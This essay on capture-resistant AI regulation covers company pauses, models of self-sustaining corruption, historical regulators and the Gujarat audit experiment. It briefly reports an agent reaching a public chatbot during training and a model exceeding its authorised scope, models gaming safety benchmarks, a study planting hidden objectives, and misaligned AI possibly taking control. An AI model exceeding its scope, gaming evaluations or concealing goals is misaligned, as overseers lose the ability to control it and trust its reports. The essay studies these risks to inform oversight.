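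Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the wait delays the next generation by seven days at most. Amodei admits that the wait is much shorter than the one he wants from Congress, and he describes his company's measures as experiments. An opportunist would gladly accept a week's delay for the publicity, so the wait is almost no evidence of motive. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier pledge to pause, so observers have little reason to treat an experiment as a commitment.

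OpenAI says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It had already suspended some training for two weeks in August, Axios reported. The September pause followed a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to TechCrunch's account, as relayed by InfoCom. A company that had just lost control of an agent had legal and commercial reasons to stop, so most opportunists would have paused too. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so that decision would have made sense for commercial reasons alone.

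The pauses are just as useful despite this, but OpenAI's restraint is weaker evidence of what the company would do if its models were dangerous in a way that customers and prosecutors had not yet noticed. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence, provided Amodei is right that no incident prompted it.

### The complaint that the proposals are too weak

Other critics think the companies have offered far too little. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build AI safely.

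Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in Amodei's outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The waiting-period formula partly supports him. If a new model made research almost instantaneous, a company subject to a 90-day wait could still produce about four generations a year, unless the agency extended the wait or a capability threshold stopped it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote on 2 December, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, that the 14-day version left him nearly speechless. He assumed that dangerous self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude, for which the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

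Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but doubts that it would constrain companies much. The leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, so requiring tests would change little unless someone decides what counts as failing. He cannot see how a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not easily game. His example is Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. He also says that the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because it would expose trade secrets.

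If these critics are right, part of the cartel charge fails. A proposal can restrict output only if it slows companies down, and a delay of at most 45 days per generation would bring the leaders little profit. A stricter rule could protect them at least as much. The pause that Sanders and Casar want would stop the leaders from advancing but let them keep selling the best models on the market. Challengers could catch up only if the law let them train models as capable as those already on sale.

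The complaints that a law is weak and that it creates a moat can also both be correct, if the law is expensive to comply with but demands little safety. Suppose every frontier developer had to commission a 2,000-page report from an evaluator of its choice, and no regulator could reject it. The cost would burden a challenger more than a leader, while a dangerous model would pass as easily as a safe one. Banks and hospitals might still prefer a supplier with a report. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear something similar. They argue that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do.

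Regulators can guard against this by publishing in advance what evidence would make them block a model, and by testing some models themselves. A developer that wanted only the approval would object to both measures, because they make it possible for its model to fail.

Bullock was fairly gentle about the October draft but harsher about the November essay. He agreed with many of Amodei's principles but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, which did none of the things the essay describes. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws. To test this, he proposed that someone turn the five principles into a strict bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities. The bill would need to include powers that a hostile president could use against Anthropic, since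 the October draft limited those powers most carefully.

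## Imperfect coordination and lasting capture

A law to slow frontier AI could remain in force long after today's executives retire. Their motives would then matter less than the condition of the body enforcing the law. Such a body, or a voluntary pact in its place, can fail in two very different ways.

Coordination is imperfect when some parties break an agreement or join it late, but its members can still notice and correct the failures. The Montreal Protocol has worked this way. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The violation could be detected and corrected because the illegal producers did not control the stations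 that measure the air, and most governments wanted the treaty to work.

Lasting capture is capture or corruption that sustains itself because the people who could end it gain from it or suffer for trying. This could happen at an AI inspectorate if its director hopes to work for a developer, its staff lose promotions when they fail a model, and its budget depends on politicians who take the developer's donations. Even if everyone there knows the tests are worthless, each of them does better by keeping quiet.

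The difference between imperfect coordination and lasting capture is whether the institution can still notice and correct its errors. A pact that a third of companies ignore may pass this test, while an inspectorate that examines every model on schedule may fail it. The term "corruption-stable", sometimes used for institutions, can mean either stably corrupt or stable against corruption, so "lasting capture" and "capture-resistant" are clearer.

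### How corruption keeps itself going

Most research on persistent corruption is about bribery. Capture can happen without any crime, for instance when an inspector softens a report hoping to get a better job, so the research applies to AI regulators only by analogy. But the incentives are similar, because in both cases an official gains by neglecting a duty and has to guess how colleagues will respond.

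Andvig and Moene (1990), in *How corruption may corrupt*, modelled a civil service in which corruption becomes safer as it spreads, because an official caught taking a bribe faces a lighter penalty if the superior who discovers it is also corrupt. The same civil service can therefore settle at a low or a high level of corruption, and a temporary disturbance can permanently move it from one to the other.

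A small example shows how this works. A corrupt act gains an official 2, and its expected penalty is 5 times the honest share of colleagues, $h$, because only honest colleagues report it. Corruption pays when

$$2 > 5h,$$

which means when $h$ is below 40%, or when more than 60% of colleagues are corrupt.

If everyone is corrupt, the expected penalty is zero. A reform that cuts the corrupt share from 100% to 70% raises the penalty to 1.5, which is still less than the gain. The newly honest officials can earn more by being corrupt, so the share climbs back to 100%. A reform that cuts the share to 50% raises the penalty to 2.5, which is more than the gain. The remaining corrupt officials then have a reason to stop as well, and nearly all the corruption eventually disappears.

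Harsher punishment raises the threshold. With a penalty of 10 times the honest share, corruption would be profitable only above 80%, and the reform that reached 70% would succeed. But where everyone is corrupt, the expected penalty stays at zero however harsh the law is, because nobody reports corruption.

The example assumes that officials are all alike, know how many of their colleagues are corrupt, and care only about money. Andvig and Moene let officials differ in how much they lose by a corrupt act, so some may stay honest even in a bad civil service. A real threshold would also be hard to locate, and a reformer might learn where it is only after a reform falls short of it.

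Reputation can have a similar effect. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) examined people whose own records outsiders can see only in part, so outsiders also judge them by their group's record. In his model, an employer chooses whether to give an agent an important task, which goes very badly if the agent cheats, or a minor one with less at stake.

Suppose a government hires outside inspectors. Giving an inspector full access to a model is worth 10 if the inspector is honest and 0 if not, while limited access is worth 6 if the inspector is honest and 4 if not. Full access is therefore better only if the inspector is more than 50% likely to be honest. The government discovers half of those who have cheated in the past. If 40 of 100 inspectors have cheated, 20 of them still have clean records, as do the 60 honest ones. An inspector with a clean record is then 75% likely to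 be honest and gets full access. If 80 have cheated, 40 of them have clean records, as do the 20 honest ones, so the likelihood falls to 33% and every inspector gets limited access.

A newcomer who has never cheated looks the same as a cheat whom nobody has discovered. If a clean record will bring no benefit for years, the newcomer may as well cheat too, and then the next generation faces the same suspicion. Tirole finds that a single period of unusual temptation can leave a society permanently corrupt if new people replace old ones slowly enough. A single crackdown has no lasting effect, because trust returns only after a long enough run of honest behaviour. He warns that he shows this asymmetry in an example and has not proved it in general.

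People who design anti-corruption programmes often assume that someone at the top is honest and lacks only the information or power to discipline subordinates. For *Why Anticorruption Reforms Fail*, Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2013) interviewed people in Kenya and Uganda and concluded that in thoroughly corrupt countries there may be no such person. Many people there might prefer an honest system, but nobody gains by being honest first. Interviews in two countries cannot show how many reforms failed for this reason, but the argument identifies a gap in proposals that give a regulator more power without explaining why its leaders would use it.

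Peiffer (2015) adds in *Corruption and collective action* that corruption persists because it solves problems for the people involved. A startup that has to wait nine months for an auditor, as in the first version of the imagined audit law, has a reason to pay for a quicker and less careful report. Hiring more auditors would remove much of that temptation by shortening the wait, which punishing the auditor does not do.

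Recruitment may also keep corruption going. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues describe how a corrupt public service attracts dishonest applicants, who then keep it corrupt, while a clean one deters them. They add that researchers had long inferred such vicious circles from lasting differences between countries without establishing the mechanism empirically. The models show that corruption could sustain itself, but not how often it does.

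### Fifty years to repair, or five

The danger of self-sustaining corruption is that it makes repair unlikely. Let an honest regulator have a 2% chance of capture each year, and a captured one a chance $r$ of repair. In the long run as many regulators fall under capture each year as recover, so the captured share $x$ satisfies

$$0.02\,(1-x)=r\,x,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac{0.02}{0.02+r}.$$

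If $r$ is 2%, capture lasts 50 years on average, and the regulator is captured half the time. If $r$ is 20%, capture lasts five years on average, and the regulator is captured only 9% of the time.

| Yearly chance of repair | Chance of being captured after 10 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 64% | 100% |
| 2% | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| 8% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

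Every regulator in the table starts out honest. After ten years, the one with a 20% chance of repair is only moderately better off than the one that can't be repaired. After 50 years the difference is very large, so a regulator's first decade gives little idea of how well it will do in the long run.

We can compare these regulators with a voluntary pact that always delivers 80% of the benefit of full cooperation. An honest regulator delivers all of that benefit and a captured one delivers none. In the long run, the easily repaired regulator delivers 91% on average, which beats the pact, while the one with a 2% chance of repair delivers only 50%. A regulator needs an 8% chance of repair to match the pact in the long run. Even the regulator with a 2% chance does better than the pact for about the first 12 years. After that it does worse than the pact each year, and by about year 29 these losses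 have cancelled its early advantage.

The comparison assumes that the yearly chances never change, that a captured regulator is useless but not harmful, and that the pact never gets worse. All three assumptions are doubtful. A captured regulator may promote its allies and drive out critics, making repair less likely each year. If it does active harm equal to, say, 50% of the benefit, the average benefit from the regulator with a 2% chance of repair falls from 50% to 25%. Pacts also decay, and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause is a small example.

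A more serious problem with the 80% figure is that a pact kept by four of five companies prevents none of the harm if the fifth builds a model that causes a catastrophe. Imperfect coordination is tolerable when each breach does limited damage, as with CFCs, where one illegal factory could not destroy the ozone layer before anyone noticed.

### The railway, trucking and airline regulators

A repair chance of 2% a year is close to the record of two American regulators of the last century. The Interstate Commerce Commission controlled entry into trucking from 1935 to 1980, and one ending in 45 years corresponds to about 2.2% a year. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry into the airline business from 1938 to 1978, and one ending in 40 years corresponds to 2.5%. Economists remember these cases because the protection lasted so long, so the cases are a poor guide to how long it lasts in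 a typical agency.

Besides limiting who could enter trucking, the commission often specified in its certificates which goods a company could carry and by which roads, so some trucks took detours or returned empty. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto and exempted trucking and railway companies from antitrust law when they jointly set rates with the commission's approval. Because the commission issued so few new certificates, a company that wanted to expand had to buy one from a competitor, and some cost millions of dollars. Companies that had bought certificates would lose that money if Congress opened the market. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, also defended the system because it helped keep wages high.

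The cost of the protection became clear in the 1950s, when federal courts ruled that Congress's exemption for the transport of farm products included dressed and frozen poultry. The Department of Agriculture found that trucking rates then fell by about a third for fresh poultry and slightly more for frozen poultry.

The airline board received 79 applications between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and granted none. During its 40 years of control it never admitted a new trunk airline, one of the large carriers that flew the main routes between states. But it had no power over airlines that flew only within one state. In the mid-1970s a passenger could fly the 338 miles between Los Angeles and San Francisco for $18.75, while the 339 miles between Chicago and Minneapolis cost $38.89 at the board's regulated fare.

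California's good weather and heavy traffic explain part of the difference, as the airlines pointed out. The high fares also didn't make the airlines very rich. They could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights. Their planes flew about half empty as a result, and much of what passengers overpaid covered the cost of empty seats.

Both systems ended because people outside the protected industries could see the damage and had the power to act on it. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the airlines in 1975 that publicised the fares within California and Texas. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to lead the airline board, and Kahn began to dismantle its rules. Congress opened the industry to competition in October 1978, against the wishes of most large airlines, and the board closed at the end of 1984. New members of the Interstate Commerce Commission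 had already begun admitting more truckers when Congress loosened the law in 1980. The number of licensed carriers rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000 in ten years. Congress abolished the commission at the end of 1995, 108 years after creating it, and gave its remaining duties to a smaller board.

Neither case proves capture by the standard of Carpenter and Moss, who found the evidence of intent incomplete even for the airlines. The railways are an especially poor example of capture. By the 1970s the commission was preventing them from cutting rates and closing unprofitable lines, and bankrupt companies operated about a fifth of the country's track. If the railways had captured the commission, they were gaining little from it by then. The cases are better evidence of how long protection lasts once companies, workers and officials have adapted to it.

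Noticing capture also depends heavily on having something to compare. Without the airlines of California and Texas, the board's defenders could have said that high fares simply reflected the cost of flying. A federal AI law that displaced every state AI law would remove the nearest comparison, which is a reason for narrow preemption even if the federal rules are good when Congress passes them.

### A border that disappeared in 1918

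The habits a government creates may outlast even its agencies. Historians describe the officials of the Habsburg Empire, which ruled much of central Europe until 1918, as fairly honest and hard-working, at least compared with those of its Ottoman and Russian neighbours. In *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (2011; published in the Economic Journal in 2016), Becker, Boeckh and colleagues asked whether people in former Habsburg territory still treat the state differently.

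The empire's old border runs through present-day Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro. In each country, people on both sides of it have lived under the same national laws for generations. The economists used a 2006 survey to compare people living within 200 kilometres of the border. Eighty-eight years after the empire fell, those on the Habsburg side trusted the courts and the police more and were less likely to pay them bribes.

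In *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions*, Becker and Woessmann (2013) report that the difference disappeared when they moved the border 100 kilometres in either direction, so a general contrast between west and east is unlikely to explain it. They found no difference in trust in presidents, parliaments or other people, which suggests that the effect came from dealings with local officials. They don't know how the habit survived. Wars and expulsions moved so many families that inheritance from parents cannot fully explain it, and schools or daily contact with officials may have played a part.

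Studies of this kind have been heavily criticised. Neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons, so a map of modern trust can match an old border by chance. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Morgan Kelly rechecked 25 studies that trace modern conditions to distant history. After simple corrections for geographical trends, the effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. According to the list in Kelly's slides, the Habsburg study was not among the 25. Its comparison of nearby places and its false borders protect it against part of the criticism. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024), Conley and Kelly proposed a harder test, which replaces the historical cause with random geographical patterns and checks whether these seem to explain modern conditions equally well.

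If the finding is right, it supports Tirole's view that a society's past behaviour shapes the next generation's. It is also encouraging, because the habit that lasted here was honesty. It is less comforting that the effect did not depend on how long a place had belonged to the empire, since even a fairly short period of good or bad administration might then have lasting effects.

### Hong Kong after 1974

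Corruption can also end quickly. In June 1973 Peter Godber, a senior British police officer in Hong Kong, fled to England while under investigation for holding more than four million Hong Kong dollars, several times his total police pay. Organised bribery was common in the police force, which also ran the office that investigated corruption. In terms of the worked example, the office's investigators depended on colleagues who were mostly corrupt, so the expected penalty was close to zero.

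In February 1974 the governor, Murray MacLehose, moved the work to a new body, the Independent Commission Against Corruption. It reported directly to him and could use a law that required officials to explain wealth beyond their salaries. The commission brought Godber back from England, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. By its own count, it prosecuted 247 officials in its first three years, 143 of them police officers. It also advised departments on how to remove opportunities for bribery, and ran a public campaign to persuade people to report it.

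In the example, the penalty from an independent commission doesn't depend on honest colleagues. If the commission adds an expected penalty of 2.5 to every corrupt act, the penalty exceeds the gain of 2 even in a department where everyone is corrupt. Deterrence no longer requires a threshold number of honest colleagues, but it depends entirely on keeping the commission honest.

The reform nearly collapsed in October 1977, when police officers demonstrated against the commission and some of them broke into its offices. MacLehose partly gave way, announcing that the commission would generally not pursue offences committed before that year. This may have helped, though many people saw it as a surrender. In Tirole's model, people with a corrupt past have less reason to be honest in future. An amnesty gives them something to lose again, provided they believe it will not be repeated. International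 surveys have ranked Hong Kong among the less corrupt places in the world since they began in the 1990s.

Robert Rotberg, in the opening essay of Dædalus' *Anticorruption* (2018), counts MacLehose among the leaders who showed that a society can change fairly quickly. He believes that reform has to come from the top and that political will makes a critical difference. Persson and colleagues would ask where an honest leader comes from if everyone profits from the system. In Hong Kong, London appointed the governor, and no elected legislature could have stopped him. Rotberg notes that most of the countries that changed in modern times were small and tightly controlled. Change took generations in his slower examples, such as Canada, whose first prime minister openly took bribes for railway contracts.

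A national AI regulator could also have an outside inspector, but no outside power would appoint its governor. It would have to rely on courts, legislators, states or foreign partners for independent authority, and a rich industry can lobby all of them.

### Whether a short life protects an arrangement

Temporary arrangements for AI seem to carry less risk of capture than permanent ones. If the chance of capture is 2% a year, an agreement that lasts five years has about a 10% chance of being captured at some point, compared with 64% for one that lasts 50 years. On this reasoning, an imperfect agreement that gives safety research a few more years is a smaller risk than a permanent agency.

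That calculation is correct for an institution that starts out uncaptured, but companies may shape a rule before it takes effect. The Chicago packers rewrote the meat inspection bill before Congress passed it. If there is a 30% chance that a rule is captured during drafting, the total risk for the five-year agreement rises from 10% to 37%. A short term does not reduce the drafting risk, and may increase it if legislators examine a temporary measure less carefully.

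Temporary measures also often become permanent. When Congress expanded surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a brief extension, it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date helps only if somebody with enough influence wants the measure to end, and a pact that protected frontier developers would have rich defenders by the time it came up for renewal. If the Habsburg result also holds for brief periods, even an agreement that ends on time could leave behind evaluators and officials who have learned to be lenient with the companies.

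An agreement can also fail by ending on schedule. If a five-year agreement expires while dangerous models are still becoming easier to build, its members have avoided capture by giving up its protection. Short agreements are much better suited to temporary problems, such as securing model weights or finishing a set of tests, than to lasting dangers.

Politics may not leave much choice between the two. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think binding international coordination on AI is close to impossible now, because the United States and China put national advantage first and international bodies can't enforce anything. They expect the opportunity to come after a crisis, as when Chernobyl led to international rules on nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks. All their examples are crises that led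 to some response, so we can't tell from them how often a crisis leads to nothing.

But a crisis would make capture at birth more likely. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises leave less time for decisions and weaken vetoes, and that frontier companies hold most of the information about what their models can do. Officials who have two weeks to write a rule will probably start from whatever text is available, and developers already have texts to offer. The paper recommends that governments draft treaties in advance and give public AI safety institutes the staff and authority to respond. Advance drafting would also give people without a commercial interest time to object.

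### Whether advanced AI would make institutions more durable

Every recovery described so far depended on human weaknesses in the old system. Officials retired, new appointees disagreed with their predecessors, and people talked. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these weaknesses. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

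The paper argues that AI could keep an institution's goals from being reinterpreted by successors after its founders die. A computer can store an AI system that embodies those goals and copy it without errors for as long as somebody maintains the copies. When a new question arises, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it. Unlike human staff, who have ambitions of their own, AI staff could pursue only the institution's goals. The institution could test them in simulations, reset them regularly and let many copies vote, so that a change in one would not matter. An institution with uncontested military and economic power could also watch everyone else closely enough to prevent any rival from emerging. The paper concludes that if most of the world's powers agreed to set up such an institution, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

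A much weaker version of this would change the outlook for AI regulators. If AI staff made both capture and repair ten times rarer, the chance of each would fall from 2% to 0.2% a year. The long-run captured share would still be 50%, but the institution would take centuries to approach it. After 50 years, a regulator that began honest would have a 9% chance of being captured, and one that began captured would have a 91% chance of still being so, compared with 44% and 56% at the ordinary rates. Durability therefore makes it far more important whether an institution starts well or badly. The paper similarly says that some kinds of stability may be necessary to preserve liberal democracy.

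AI staff would also change the threshold model. Human officials become corrupt one at a time, but a thousand copies of one AI model are likely to share the same faults. The share of honest colleagues could fall from 100% to zero after a single bad update, without a stage at which a reformer could intervene. It could return to 100% just as quickly if someone outside still had the authority to replace the model.

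One good objection to the argument is that it requires a solution to alignment, which the paper concedes nobody has. The most capable agents of 2026 did not reliably stay within the tasks their developers gave them, and nobody could build a lasting institution on such agents. Forethought answers that if alignment fails while AI keeps improving, misaligned systems will probably take control, which would also change human institutions.

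Even aligned AI systems might change as they learn. Human values seem to be a mixture of many habits and intuitions that gradually shift with experience, and AI systems may be similar. The paper's most extreme remedy is to stop an institution from thinking about difficult questions, or to halt technological progress altogether. An institution that did this would sacrifice a lot for stability and would probably lose to a rival that kept learning, unless it already dominated every rival.

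That dominance is the condition an ordinary regulator is least likely to meet. An AI agency in one country still faces courts, elections, foreign developers and a legislature that can abolish it, as Congress abolished the airline board. The paper describes what would be feasible and says little about how likely it is. It allows that almost nobody might want to found an institution they could never change. AI could also make capture easier to repair, for example by comparing every safety report a regulator has accepted with what the model later did, which would take human auditors years.

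A more immediate problem does not depend on AGI. A regulator that used AI to read safety reports and test models would want the most capable system it could get. Only a few companies make those systems, so the regulator would probably have to rent one from a company it inspects.

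## How to build regulators and auditors that resist capture

A regulator that rents its AI from a company it inspects depends on that company, even if everyone involved is honest. Nearly every overseer depends on somebody. Who chooses the overseer, who pays it, who checks its work and what ends its mandate determine whether the firms it oversees can exploit that dependence. A field experiment in India changed the first three of these arrangements and measured the effects.

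### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about 200 to 300 dollars), while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

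Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
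- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat ones.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading $a_p$ and the repeat reading $b_p$ for each pollutant $p$, and divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings:

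$$\Delta_p=\frac{a_p-b_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor who understated every pollutant by half a standard deviation would score −0.5. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably draw less attention than a spotless result. Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to file such a false reading. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

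A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at the plants under the new rules had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The higher fee alone would probably not have been enough. By the researchers' estimate, doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the fee rose by only 21,000. Without checks, an auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing numbers would have earned more than an honest one. Duflo and colleagues also argue that checks alone would have been weak, because factories that could choose their auditors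 would still have given business to those with a reputation for leniency.

The experiment lasted two years, which may be too short for factories to learn how to bribe auditors they had not chosen. The reform also depended on a regulator willing to punish violations, and it did nothing about the plants that submitted no audit, about 30% in both groups. Still, the evidence is unusually good, because plants were randomly assigned to the reform, which rules out most other explanations. In 2015, Gujarat wrote the random assignment of auditors into its audit rules.

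AI is harder to audit than pollution. A second team can check a pollution reading by sampling the same outlet with the same instruments, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would resist human control. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing is premature for this reason. She adds that companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute, and that good scores on safety benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to game them. In that case, a second evaluator running the same benchmarks would also be misled.

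One way to check auditors is to test them on planted flaws. In 2012, the economist David Rahman proposed that an employer secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. AI developers can already do this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. A public body could regularly plant such flaws and pay auditors partly by how many they found, though auditors might become good at finding planted flaws and still miss natural ones.

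### Credit ratings, aircraft and nuclear power

Credit rating agencies worked much like the auditors in Gujarat. Moody's and its competitors first sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 they started charging the companies whose bonds they rated. An issuer that disliked a rating could take its next bond to another agency. The danger grew when banks began packaging mortgages into complicated securities, because a handful of banks brought the agencies much of that business. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

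The downgrades alone do not prove bias, because an honest forecaster might also have missed the fall in house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two comparisons that offer stronger evidence. In one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Another study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

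In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a remedy similar to Gujarat's. A public board would have assigned each new mortgage security to a rating agency. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required a study instead, and issuers still choose their agencies. Opponents of assignment reasonably argued that agencies would stop improving their methods if they received the same work regardless. Paying agencies for accuracy would help, but it may take years to learn whether a bond's rating was right.

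The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the work of certifying new planes. Boeing selected and paid about 1,500 such employees, and a few dozen FAA officials supervised them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from the company. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a control system that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

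Delegation was only part of the cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the control system, and the pilots could have misled independent inspectors too. But a certifier with nothing to lose by annoying Boeing would have found it easier to insist on a second sensor.

The FAA had delegated the work because it could not do everything itself. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each new person who does the delegated work. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new planes. Boeing issues them on alternate weeks, and the FAA's own inspectors issue them in the others. Alternating lets the FAA compare the two sets of decisions, much as the repeat readings did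 in Gujarat.

The Atomic Energy Commission had conflicting duties, a problem that changing its source of funding would not have fixed. Under a 1954 law, it had to both promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972, some of the government's own reactor experts said they doubted that the commission's safety rules were adequate. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development of nuclear power to another agency.

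The split changed the regulator's legal purpose immediately, but its habits changed more slowly because the old commission's regulatory staff moved to the new one. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced some of the regulator's practices. A split may also make a regulator too cautious, because it gets no credit when the industry succeeds. In 2024 Congress told the nuclear regulator not to unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

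Industry funding is much less dangerous when the payer cannot withhold it. The nuclear industry pays nearly all of its regulator's budget. Industry also paid for the audits that failed in Gujarat, but the law makes nuclear fees compulsory, and a reactor owner who dislikes a decision cannot take the money to a more lenient regulator.

The United States has not separated the regulation of AI from its promotion, as it did for nuclear power in 1974. The federal centre that tests frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would have made the same department responsible for asking a judge to stop a dangerous model. Because the department also has to answer to the president when AI exports disappoint, it would have a reason to delay going to court.

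### What the state audit bills leave open

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would originally have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage to property. The attorney general could have revoked a body's licence if, for instance, the body lost its independence from the industry.

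This would have been close to the old system in Gujarat, with certified auditors, customers who choose among them, and an official who can withdraw their certification. The legal defence would have made it worse, because the more a certificate is worth, the more a developer gains by finding a lenient certifier. If protection from lawsuits were worth 50 million dollars to a developer, an auditor known for passing everyone could charge far more than the cost of its tests. The simplest fix would be to keep the licences and let the attorney general assign the certifier.

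AB 1405, introduced in the same session, proposed a state register in which AI auditors would enrol and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. This would provide a check on auditors, but only after somebody complained. Oversight is stronger in American accounting, where a nonprofit body under federal supervision has inspected the auditors of listed companies since 2002 and can fine them. However, the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that it should also force companies to change auditors regularly, but the law left this out.

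Illinois went further than either Californian bill with SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory. This matters because a developer that loses interest can drop a voluntary evaluation. But compulsion also creates a market of reluctant customers, as the High Court did in Gujarat, who tend to shop for the cheapest report that satisfies the law. Evaluators would have no reason to compete for their business this way if the state assigned them and paid them from a common fund.

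Assigning evaluators at random would be harder in AI than among textile factories, because a nonprofit that knows about pathogens cannot do much to evaluate a model's hacking skills. The state could choose evaluators at random within each specialty, but this only works if each specialty has at least two qualified evaluators, which is doubtful at present.

### Who chose METR and Accenture

Embedded evaluators see frontier AI more closely than any other outsiders, and the AI companies choose them. Anthropic's standard for independence, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's two best-known choices, METR and the consulting company Accenture, have both faced accusations.

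One accusation against METR concerns its funding. The American Conservative writes that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a longer version of the charge by the Substack author Kevin Bass, but Protos did not check it. Bass argues that Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, helps fund METR through his philanthropy with wealth that includes Anthropic shares.

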